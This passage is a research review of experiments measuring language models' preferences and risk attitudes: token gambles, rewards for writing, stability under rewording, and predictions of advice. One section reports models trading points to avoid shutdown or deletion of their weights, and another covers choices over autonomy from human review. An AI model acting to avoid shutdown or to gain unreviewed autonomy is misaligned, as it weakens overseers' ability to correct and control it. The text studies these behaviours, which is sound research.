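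The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, postmortems on technical failures, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. For DeepSeek V3.2, for example, saving 60 giraffes was near the top of the animal ranking and saving one jellyfish was at the bottom.

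A panel of three other models compared 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The first row of the table gives the results, and the other rows come from control experiments with the same tasks and judges. Each figure is the share of comparisons won by the version named first, excluding ties.

| Versions compared | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
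|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked vs. low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Exhortation to try hard vs. none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs. "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome vs. no stated outcome | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| High-ranked outcome vs. the prompt without exhortation | 48.6% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

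The 95% confidence interval for the main result is 48.7–53.6%, which includes chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task reliably favored the high-ranked outcome. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

Any effect the experiment missed must be small. The panel tied on more than half of the 8,400 pairs. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the top of the confidence interval corresponds to winning only about 51.7% of all comparisons.

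### What the control experiments rule out

This result can't be explained by tasks that leave no room for improvement or judges that can't recognize it, because exhorting the model to work hard reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Both prompts in that experiment promised funding for a children's hospital, and one also told the model that the work was extremely important and needed its maximum effort. The exhortation made essays about 17 words longer and postmortems about 66 words longer, with more rare words. High-ranked outcomes had no reliable effect on any of the features measured.

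The models might also have ignored the sentence about the sponsor. To check this, Zhou and Ackerman replaced the promised outcome with something harmful, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Even excluding refusals, the resulting entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for a competition with no stated outcome. The sentence therefore affected what the models wrote.

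This control is less conclusive than the exhortation, because developers train models not to help with harmful projects. Writing a weak abstract may be a mild form of refusal, and it doesn't show that an attractive outcome could improve the writing. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the high-ranked side won 57.3% of the time. In a blog post about the study, *Do LLMs have desires*, Ackerman traces the advantage at that extreme entirely to political policies. The models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low without writing better for those they ranked high, which supports the refusal interpretation.

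Another possibility is that models already do their best, so no reward could make them do better. This seems to be true of standard tests in science, mathematics and coding. Ackerman reports that even a strongly worded prompt about a prestigious award didn't raise scores on three such tests, so the researchers turned to writing tasks. There, the award prompt easily beat a baseline prompt, which shows that the models could write better than they did when offered high-ranked outcomes. Those offers failed to beat the baseline.

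A weaker version of the objection still applies. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the user's purpose, so a model may change its effort only when a prompt asks it to. Similarly, a professional translator might take equal care over every client's text while strongly preferring one client's cause. The study also had no human participants, so we don't know how much better people would write for a sponsor's hypothetical donation.

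The experiment also measured effort, whereas many side payments compensate an agent for a decision, such as accepting a later shipping date. The sponsor never offered the model anything for itself. The result is good evidence that a high fitted utility doesn't make an outcome an effective reward for better work, but it doesn't show whether a payment would change a model's decision about whether to accept an agreement.

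### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Preferences predict some kinds of behavior. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed frontier models. Each model compared every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and also ranked 36 of them directly. The results of the two methods correlated closely (0.91–0.92).

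In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The resulting rankings correlated with the models' own preferences at 0.94–0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80–0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57–0.83.

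The advice is weaker evidence than those correlations suggest, because asking which recipient a user should choose is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to use its own taste. The refusals are more informative because refusing is a different kind of behavior from stating a preference. But a model trained to avoid controversy might both rank controversial recipients low and refuse to discuss them.

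The effects were much smaller when the task had a right answer. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win a donation for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. For one of the two that improved, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427.

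The researchers found no significant effect on 53 general-assistant tasks or 16 cybersecurity tasks. On these tasks they tested only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training for helpfulness may override a model's preferences when it has a task to complete, or the preferences may be shallow associations from training data that produce consistent rankings but little else. Either would explain why preferences show up in open questions and almost disappear when there is a correct answer. If helpfulness is overriding real preferences, a reward might still influence a decision that the instructions leave open, but if the preferences are shallow associations, it would have little effect.

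*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to direct questions to estimate their preferences about their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then uses those estimates to predict outcomes in the final round of several games, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff, so a model's answers to questions about money may be a poor guide to how it treats money in a game.

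### Tokens for the model, another AI or a human

Mikaelson and colleagues varied who received the tokens in their benchmark and what the tokens could be used for. As in their other token experiments, a certainty equivalent (CE) of about 9.5 indicates risk neutrality.

At first, the tokens had no stated use. Five of the nine models still distinguished between recipients, and each of the five was at least as cautious for a human as for any other recipient. Claude Opus 5 was most cautious for a human, less cautious for itself, and least cautious for another AI. Kimi K3 was also most cautious for a human, but it took more risk for itself than for another AI.

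The researchers then told the models what the final number of tokens would determine. If the recipient was the model itself or another AI, the tokens determined either how many extra GPU cores (computing hardware) it would get or how strongly its future responses would be steered toward helpfulness. A human recipient would get $10 per token. The table shows the CE when the tokens had no consequence and how much each consequence changed it.

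| Model and recipient | CE, nothing attached | Change with GPU cores | Change with steering | Change with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, for itself | 9.10 | −0.51 | −1.06 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5, for another AI | 9.48 | −0.89 | −1.18 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5, for a human | 7.98 | not tested | not tested | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Kimi K3, for itself | 9.60 | −0.29 | −0.73 | not tested |
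| Kimi K3, for another AI | 9.18 | −0.28 (not significant) | −0.59 | not tested |
| Kimi K3, for a human | 7.76 | not tested | not tested | +0.39 |

Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence, and GPT-5.6 responded to none. Across all models, 20 of 42 usable comparisons showed a statistically significant change, and 18 of those were toward more caution. Most changes were small, and only two, both for Opus 5 with steering, were larger than one token. Qwen3-8B counts as responsive because of a change of 0.10 tokens.

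A model might choose more cautiously because each additional GPU core is worth less to it than the one before, or because it becomes careful whenever a prompt mentions consequences, so a more cautious choice doesn't show that it wants the cores. These choices also can't be used to estimate the size of λ, because a model that cares a lot about GPU cores and one that barely cares would choose the same way if their utility curves had the same shape. We would expect GPT-5.6's constant CE of 9.5 if it valued every core equally, but also if it ignored the cores and compared the numbers.

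The experiment never offered a model money for itself. Mikaelson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that such an offer would matter much to a model: AIs can't currently use money to obtain resources such as GPUs for themselves, and they don't need money to keep running.

Even goods that seem more relevant to an AI may not be rewards to it. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, an AI chooses between a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. In one response, Opus 5 took the guaranteed 14 and wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." When the guaranteed number was 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the gamble's average and chose the gamble. On a price list, Opus's answer would count as extreme risk aversion, although its stated reason was that more autonomy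 isn't necessarily better. The researchers warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model decides.

Claude Opus 5.5 always refused to answer when the tokens were for itself, even when nothing was attached to them, and refused 69% of the time when they were for a human. Its refusals often depended on wording. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the guaranteed option first. These refusals are therefore poor evidence that it objects to being rewarded.

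### Shutdown, deletion and free time

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested a wider range of goods specific to AIs. They adapted the game that Keeling and colleagues used to study pain, in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also led to a penalty: less GPU power, restricted capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight, or a chance that someone would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned free time. The researchers varied the intensity from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times.

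Intensity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions. The researchers classified only five combinations as coherent trade-offs, 17 as weak and 26 as no trade-off. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, account for 12 of the 26 combinations with no trade-off.

The figure of five is probably too low. The "weak" group includes Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to restricted capabilities, where its rate of picking 3 ranged from 0% to 100%. That response missed the stricter category because the rate didn't move in the same direction at every step. With 50 answers per level, chance alone can produce a small reversal.

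Deletion had the clearest effect. Sonnet 4.5 picked 3, which earned an extra point, when the chance of deletion was 40%, but gave up that point when the chance was 50%. If the model was maximizing its expected points and counted deletion as a fixed loss of points, that loss was between 2 and 2.5 points. GPT-5 and GPT-4o switched at similar probabilities. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the point even at 10%, which implies a loss of at least 10 points on the same assumption, yet its choices didn't change with the length of a shutdown.

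The two-point figure is hard to take literally because points in the game can't be exchanged for anything. Deletion may matter little to Sonnet 4.5, or the model may have treated deletion as an unlikely result of a number game. Avoiding a penalty also meant going against the stated goal, as it did in the pain game.

Free time, the only reward in the study, had little effect. Three of the eight models responded significantly to the amount on offer, and the researchers classified all three responses as weak. Zhou and Ackerman also found that harmful outcomes made writing worse, but attractive ones didn't improve it. Models may respond more readily to penalties than to rewards, although training to avoid harm could produce the same pattern even if models had no concern for their own interests.

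A model might avoid shutdown or deletion only because it couldn't earn more points afterward. To test this, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck told the models that the game was in its final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, and Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 less often, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

The researchers think GPT-5's results partly support the explanation, because its response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round. But the estimated slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final round had a fifth as many answers, so the smaller sample alone could explain the loss of significance.

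### Indifference or disbelief

Models may not value money or the other rewards on offer, or they may not believe that anyone will deliver them. All of this evidence fits both explanations. They are hard to tell apart from behavior, because an agent that thinks a promised dollar has a 1% chance of arriving acts as if its λ were a hundredth of its true size.

The experiments gave models little reason to believe the promises. According to the benchmark paper, the researchers weren't trying to convince models that the tokens would pay out. *Beyond Mimicry* acknowledges that its researchers had no way to deliver the outcomes. For example, they couldn't give a commercial model free time, because it runs only when someone sends it a request, and only its developer could change that.

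A reader of *Do LLMs have desires* suggested that the models could probably tell that the sponsor was fictional. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes had changed the models' behavior in the same prompts. He added that two other models had read the written reasoning and seldom found suspicion in it, but much more often found signs that the models took the scenario at face value.

The models' written reasoning is better evidence that they believed in the sponsor than their response to harmful outcomes is. A model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons may avoid it even in an obvious fiction. But a model can also take a scenario at face value in writing without expecting a real payment. The study didn't include the most capable models, and Ackerman expects experiments on those to need more careful prompts.

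Delivering the rewards would be a more direct test. Researchers could make real donations, or give an agent an account for buying extra computing time for its later tasks, and let it see each payment arrive. They could then vary the amount and check whether the agent accepts a more demanding request for a larger payment. If disbelief is the problem, the agent should respond more strongly as it sees more promises kept, while an indifferent agent's choices would stay the same.

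The operator of a mechanism can overcome a model's doubt that it will be paid by paying reliably, but a record of payment won't make the money matter to an indifferent model. With such a model, the operator would have to pay the person or company the model represents and rely on the model to pursue the payoff it has been assigned.

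## How stable the measurements are

A certainty equivalent is useful only if it predicts choices beyond the ones used to measure it. The easiest test is to ask the same question again. A harder test is to reword the question without changing the gamble, and the hardest is to change the kind of decision, for instance from gambles over tokens to medical choices. A measurement is called stable if it changes little when the question is repeated or reworded, and consistent across contexts if it holds for other kinds of decisions.

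People's answers about their risk tolerance are only moderately repeatable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.57 between people's answers to a single risk-tolerance question and their answers six months later. Language models have failed some consistency tests. Irrelevant options changed their choices between portfolios, and different questions about dollar values produced conflicting answers.

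### Repeating and rewording one gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues tested stability by offering models a choice between the gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6, and asked each version of each question 50 times.

The 37 structural versions change the wording or layout of the prompt but keep the same gamble. Some give the probability as a decimal or as "5 in 10 times", and others put the options in a table or a code block. Many change only the tone, making the instructions read like a legal contract, a game show or a detective novel. The 31 semantic versions add a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a remark that the user's poker group will see the answer. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, asked for answers in three formats, and showed the eleven sure amounts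 either together or one at a time.

The first row of the table gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent (CE) when nothing changes. The other rows give the largest difference in CE between versions. All figures are in tokens, and larger numbers mean less stability.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
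| Structural wording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Opus 5 was less stable than the other models in Mikaelson and colleagues' measurements. Their text calls it "substantially more stable", which must be a slip. Wording may affect Opus 5 even more than their numbers show, because the rows for structural wording and added sentences cover only the 80% of versions whose results were closest together, which leaves out the most disruptive wordings.

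Opus 5's certainty equivalent (CE) for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average changes by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts are shown together or separately. That is more than the 1.12-token difference between its choices for itself and for a human, and about three-quarters of the rise from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6. Repeating a single prompt would not reveal such effects of presentation. With 50 repetitions, a standard deviation of 0.312 gives a standard error of 0.04 tokens, but swapping the order of the options moves the result by more than 20 times that error.

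Some of the variation in Opus 5's results across versions may be reasonable, because some of the added sentences are relevant to the choice. One version says that the tokens convert to compute credits for the model, and another says that they have no use. Two of the structural versions assign a payoff by telling the model that its goal is to maximize its tokens. Changes to the order or layout of the options give the model no such reason to choose differently.

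The zeros for the other models show only that no rewording moved their CE past the next row of the list. The sure amounts are one token apart, so a model whose true CE moved between 9.1 and 9.9 with every rewording would still appear perfectly stable.

The researchers also ran a smaller set of these tests on the fifteen OpenAI models described earlier. Later generations and larger models were generally steadier, both when the researchers repeated a prompt and when they changed how they asked.

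### Why newer models are steadier

As OpenAI's models became more stable, they also became more risk neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both changes happened because newer models calculate the expected value (EV) of each option and choose the higher one. That calculation gives the same answer whether the question is written like a contract or a detective novel. As evidence, they note that the early OpenAI models were closer to risk neutral when they saw all the sure amounts at once and when they wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

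The older models' written explanations show that they usually weren't bad at arithmetic. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using realistic scenarios and gambles for tokens that a person could exchange for money. They collected all 13,538 choices that went against the option with the higher expected value, plus a sample of choices that favored it. Two models from other developers then classified the explanations without knowing which model had written them, and the researchers kept only the classifications on which the two substantially agreed.

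Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of their departures from expected value, and the stated value was rarely wrong. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). The older models therefore usually identified the option that was worth more on average but chose the other one because of details in the story.

In six of the seven families, the newer model departed from EV less often, with GLM as the exception. Among explanations for choices that followed EV, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose in every family. It rose most in OpenAI's, from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The change seems to be in how models use the calculation rather than in whether they can do it. Written explanations may not reflect how a model decides, but the choices moved in the same direction.

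Models can be stable without maximizing EV. In some scenarios, the gamble's worse outcome triggers a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models accept much less than the EV to avoid these gambles, yet rewording moves their switch point by only 1–6% of the distance between the gamble's two outcomes. When the worse outcome is just a smaller number, such as lower revenue, rewording moves the switch point by 15–24% of that distance.

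Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the scenario points to one clear rule, whether that rule is "maximize the average" or "never let the bridge close". This conclusion is based on only three scenarios of each type, but it fits the evidence better than their simpler explanation.

### Is a stable calculation a stable preference?

Economists usually define a preference by an agent's choices, not by the process that produces them. By that standard, an agent that always picks the option with the higher expected number of dollars has linear utility for dollars, even if it chooses by multiplying payoffs by their probabilities. People follow rules too, and an auction operator only needs to know what the bidder will do.

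The rule applies to the numbers in the prompt, but the same outcome can be described with different numbers. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, the manager of a teachers' pension fund can choose a guaranteed annual return or a fund that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade, with equal probability. The two rates average 7%, but each dollar grows to either $3.11 or $1.22. The average of those amounts is $2.16, which is what steady growth of 8% a year would produce.

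If the guaranteed return is 7.5%, an agent that averages the annual rates takes the guarantee, while one that averages the final balances takes the gamble. A model that averages whatever figures it is given would therefore switch from the guarantee to the gamble if the rates were converted into balances, although the investment would be the same. The rewording tests couldn't detect this because they always stated payoffs as numbers of tokens.

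This problem appeared in Opus 5's answers. When the guaranteed return was 5%, it chose the guarantee in one response and the gamble in another, and justified both choices with calculations. In the first response, it wrote that the guarantee was better for an investor with a relative risk aversion coefficient of about 5. In the second, it wrote that the gamble was better even with a coefficient of 10. These claims seem contradictory, since a more risk-averse investor should like the gamble less.

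Both claims are correct, but Opus 5 calculated a different quantity for each. A coefficient of 5 applied to the final balance makes the gamble worth a steady 3.7% a year, less than the guarantee. A coefficient of 10 applied to one year's growth makes it worth 5.9%, more than the guarantee.

The calculation also doesn't cover every gamble in dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable on tokens but became more cautious as the stakes rose, and Mikaelson and colleagues say that its stability on tokens is not enough to show a general policy of maximizing EV. Their finding is better described as a stable procedure for one type of question. That may be all a mechanism needs if every outcome comes with a dollar value. But if the agent has to work out for itself what an outcome is worth, as it does when it prices a flight or an apartment, it also needs a way to choose the values it averages.

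### Realistic scenarios

The pension fund is one of thirteen realistic scenarios in the benchmark. Six are about people, including a choice between two crops during a drought and a plan to restore an ecosystem by releasing wolves. The other seven are about an AI's own situation, such as its computing speed, its user ratings or how many decisions it may make without human review. All thirteen offer a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

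The scenarios differ in their amounts as well as their stories, and some models' choices change with the amounts alone. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore used the anchor study, in which models chose between plain dollar gambles, to predict how each model would treat a gamble of the same size and spread with no story. Any difference between that prediction and the model's choices in the scenario is the effect of the story.

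Several models showed hardly any effect. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't differ significantly from its prediction in any scenario, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro differed only for the pension fund, where all three became more cautious. All four models treated years of a patient's life, tonnes of grain and computing speed much as they treated dollars.

Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios, most of all when its own autonomy was at stake. In that scenario, the gamble let the AI make either 10 or 80 of every 100 decisions alone. On a scale from 0 (the gamble's worse outcome) to 1 (its better outcome), Opus 5's switch point, the lowest guarantee it would accept instead of the gamble, started below 0.5 and fell by 0.44. It would therefore have accepted a guarantee of barely more than 10 decisions.

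Llama 4 Maverick moved the other way and was closer to risk neutral with a story than without one. Its explanations suggest that when the prompt gave only numbers, it treated the decision maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and filled in a default, which was sometimes cautious, and that it no longer needed the default once the prompt described a decision maker with a purpose.

Across the seven families, context changed 65 of 131 usable results for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones, counting both token gambles and realistic scenarios. How cautious the newer models were varied with context, but none of the nine models in the main study was clearly risk averse in some contexts and clearly risk seeking in others.

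Inconsistency isn't always a fault. Pension funds owe fixed amounts to retired teachers, who would suffer more from a shortfall than they would gain from an equal surplus. A manager who took the same risks with the teachers' savings as with game tokens would be consistent but would do the job badly. Mikaelson and colleagues note that the nearly risk-neutral models ignored diminishing returns and were "strikingly unswayed" by legal and ethical constraints.

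The scenarios don't establish whether Opus 5 was more careful about risk or, as its remarks about autonomy suggest, valued the quantities differently. In an appendix, the researchers conclude that certainty equivalents from price lists don't reliably profile a model. They propose reporting how cautious the model is on average, whether any context reverses its attitude, and how sharply it switches from the gamble to the sure amount.

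### What refusals leave out

Claude Opus 5.5 received all the same tests but refused too many prompts to be included in the analysis. It refused 70% of the prompts in scenarios about AIs and 33% in scenarios about people. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, so the researchers couldn't investigate them. They suspect that the wording triggered the filter, rather than the decision itself, because the refusal rate could depend on which option came first.

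Leaving out Opus 5.5 was reasonable, because a switch point can't be fitted to missing answers. But the trend toward stability therefore describes only models that answer. Whether Opus 5.5 answers depends heavily on irrelevant details, and by that measure the newest Claude model in the study was also the least stable. The same problem would arise in an auction if a bidder sometimes failed to bid because of how someone phrased the invitation.

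### Surveys, lotteries and advice

A price list may give the same result every time and still be a poor predictor of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Fish and colleagues tested which measurements of risk attitude predict the advice models give users. They began with 840 people and 54 models from six companies.

The study's screening removed almost half of the models. To pass, a model had to answer at least 95% of a set of questions about risky decisions correctly, give similar survey answers each time, and make lottery choices that were close to having a single switch point. It also had to give equally risky advice in at least 40% of comparisons between its own responses to the same dilemma. Twenty-nine models passed, so the results describe models that had already shown some stability. The researchers also excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks or seemed to be using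 AI, which left 547. More capable models were more consistent on all eight tests in the study, although the evidence was weak for small lotteries.

The main survey, a standard one from psychology, has 30 questions about how likely the respondent is to do things such as skydiving or disagreeing with an authority figure. Each answer is a number from 1 to 7, where 7 means very likely. The lotteries were the $10 and the larger price lists described earlier.

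To measure how risky advice was, Fish and colleagues asked 254 people to each write two risky dilemmas from their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. The models wrote responses, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged which of two responses was riskier. In a second test, models and people rated pairs of responses, one from Grok 4.20, which tends to give risky advice, and one from the more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra. The people rated responses to their own dilemmas. Another 293 people wrote responses to strangers' dilemmas.

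The table shows how well the survey and the $10 lotteries predicted a preference for Grok's response, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | 29 models | 254 people |
|---|---|---|
| Change in preference per survey point | 0.527 | 0.168 |
| Variation explained by the survey | 27.8% | 1.7% |
| Variation explained by the $10 lotteries | 4.7% (not significant) | 0.1% (not significant) |

Surveys predicted which advice models and people preferred, but lotteries did not. The same was true of the advice that models wrote. However, surveys did not predict how risky people's written advice was, so models resemble people only partly.

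Fish and colleagues describe the survey's predictive power as "amplified" in models, because the slope in the first row of the table is about three times as large for models as for people. But models differ much less from each other on the survey, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points compared with 0.72 for people. A difference of one standard deviation therefore predicts a similar change in preference for both groups, 0.16 points for models and 0.12 for people. The difference between the two slopes is also just short of statistical significance.

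For written advice, the published scores imply that a model one standard deviation above the survey average would give the riskier of two responses about 54% of the time, ignoring ties, which is slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Models from the same company often resemble each other, so 29 models provide less evidence than 29 unrelated agents would. Anthropic's models, for example, had high survey scores and disliked Grok's advice less than most other models did. Fish and colleagues don't report a comparison within companies, but when the published scores are compared that way, the slope for preferred advice falls from 0.53 to about 0.1. The slope for written advice doesn't fall, but both within-company estimates are very uncertain.

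The paper's own checks mostly support the result. Two other models, used as judges, ranked the advice almost identically, and having various models rewrite the responses in their own style made little difference. But Gemini's judgments matched people's labels exactly only 66% of the time, compared with 39% for random answers. The survey predicted better when models reasoned for longer, and with the least reasoning it no longer predicted written advice. The five newer models that passed the screening roughly followed the same pattern.

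The researchers also checked whether models were simply giving users the advice they seemed to want. For each additional point on the model's own survey score, it recommended the riskier option 5.1 percentage points more often. For each additional point on the user's score, the increase was 3.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, the margin of error for that estimate includes 5.1, so the user's score may matter as much as the model's.

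### Why lotteries may fail to predict advice

The $10 lotteries couldn't have predicted much in models, since about half had exactly the same score. The larger lotteries separated the models but still didn't predict their advice. One reason is that most Claude models were relatively adventurous on the survey but cautious about money. Opus 5, for example, gave itself 5 out of 7 for whitewater rafting at high water.

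Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's survey answers reflect openness to experience and its lottery answers reflect financial caution. If so, answers to the survey's financial questions should agree better with the lottery answers, but using only those questions gave similar results. A model's guess about the user's savings may explain more of the mismatch, since savings matter for the large lotteries but have little to do with survey questions about rafting.

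Lotteries can still be useful for studying payments, even though choices between them didn't predict advice. Price lists try to measure whether a second $100 is worth as much to a model as the first, and whether the model would encourage someone to change careers is weak evidence of that. But the failure to predict advice is a reason not to describe a model as generally "risk averse" because of its choices between gambles.

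When a model advises a user, the user's answers are another source of instability. *Same Person, Different Advice* examines how much financial advice changes when the same person answers a risk-tolerance question differently the second time. Even if such answers were more reliable than in any known retest of a single question, six models would change their advice 1.3–1.5 times as much as they should. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would change its advice by close to the right amount. A model that always responds the same way to the same answer could therefore still give unstable advice by relying too heavily on that answer.

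### Decisions that follow a model's own risk rating

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about consistency across contexts in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment, and dividing money among three assets. In each task, the participant rated the risk from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed in one of five categories from most cautious to most aggressive.

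The measure is based on a fitted curve that gives the expected decision category at each risk rating. Averaging the curve's height over all ratings from 0 to 100 gives a score between 1 and 5, and a higher score means that the participant acts more aggressively at a given level of perceived risk. The score is meant to separate a model that doesn't detect a danger from one that detects it and goes ahead anyway. It isn't a certainty equivalent, because participants don't choose between a gamble and a sure amount.

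The researchers also repeated identical situations 30 times each. The table's second column shows how much the risk ratings varied, as a percentage of their average, and the third shows how often a model made its most common decision when its ratings were similar. The last three columns rank the models from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6).

| Model | Variation in rating | Same decision at similar rating | Drone | Patient | Investment |
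|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the six models rank in the same order in all three tasks. The exception is Grok 4, which was the most aggressive drone pilot but the most cautious model in both other tasks. Removing a model after seeing the results makes agreement easier to find, but this much agreement is still unlikely to be luck. If the three rankings were random and unrelated, the probability that removing one model would leave the other five in the same order in all three would be at most 1 in 2,400.

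The models' order may be stable for a reason unrelated to risk attitude. Suppose two models are given the same market and both put a third of the money in the most volatile asset, but one rates the risk at 40 and the other at 80. The second gets a more aggressive score because it takes the same position while reporting twice the risk. If it tends to use higher numbers, it will look aggressive in all three tasks, and the order will stay the same even if the models' willingness to take risks changes between tasks. In the drone task, the rating may also reflect how the flight went, because the model gives it after the flight.

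The ranking of models can also stay the same while each model's behavior changes greatly. If every model demanded twice the risk premium in medical decisions that it demanded for tokens, the ranking would be the same in both, but nobody could predict the medical premium from the token premium alone. Sun and colleagues compare models with each other, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues ask whether each model's own switch point, which a designer needs in order to set a payment, stays in place.

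The three tasks are also similar in form, since each puts the model in a professional role and asks for a risk rating as well as a decision. Fish and colleagues found that results agreed best between tests of the same type, and that lotteries agreed with neither surveys nor advice. A model's rank in the drone task may therefore predict its rank in another task with risk ratings better than it predicts its choices between gambles. Researchers could check how much the ratings matter by giving every model the same one, for example by saying that an expert puts the risk at 60, and then comparing the decisions.

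## Experiments that change a model's risk attitude

A model's risk attitude could come from the text it first learned from, the later training that turned it into an assistant, or the way someone asks the question. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes, because models from different companies differ in all of them. Several research groups have therefore changed one thing about a model and measured its choices again. Their results also help show whether a principal could choose its agent's risk attitude instead of accepting the default.

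### Fifty models and a safety ranking

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, argue that training models to behave ethically makes them more cautious. They began by giving 50 models five tasks, 100 times each, and asked for the answer alone, without reasoning:

- **Self-description.** The model says whether it is risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving.
- **Rating.** It rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
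- **Bet.** It has $10 and can stake any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times" the stake.
- **Six gambles.** It picks one of six gambles with two equally likely payoffs. They range from a certain 28 (scored 1) to a gamble that pays 2 or 70 (scored 6).
- **Portfolio.** It divides $100 between a stock fund with an average return of 9.08% and a Treasury bond that returns 4.25%. The score, from 0 to 10, is the share in stocks.

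The researchers conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona". The models' ranking on the portfolio task stayed nearly the same when the stakes rose a hundredfold, but the same model's choices on different tasks imply very different risk attitudes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average stake of $4.88 implies a relative risk aversion coefficient of about 0.14 if the money in the prompt is all it has. Its portfolio score of 6.79 implies a coefficient of about 2.2.

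The wording of the bet is also ambiguous. If a winner keeps the stake and also receives 2.5 times that amount, each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent should stake all $10. If the 2.5 times is the whole payout, each dollar staked loses 17.5 cents on average, and it should stake nothing.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, staked $4.10 and $5.74 on average, with standard deviations of $4.85 and $4.76. These standard deviations are close to the largest possible for stakes between $0 and $10, so nearly all of the stakes must have been at or near $0 or $10. The models may have been maximizing expected value every time but interpreting the bet in two different ways.

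Ouyang and colleagues compared the models' risk attitudes with a safety ranking from the company Enkrypt AI. Models ranked as safer tended to be more cautious, but the link was weak. The ranking accounted for about 9% of the variation in risk attitudes measured with the rating task and 8% with the portfolio task. This correlation doesn't establish that safety training causes caution, because the safer models may differ from the rest in size, age and developer.

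### Tuning five models on ethical answers

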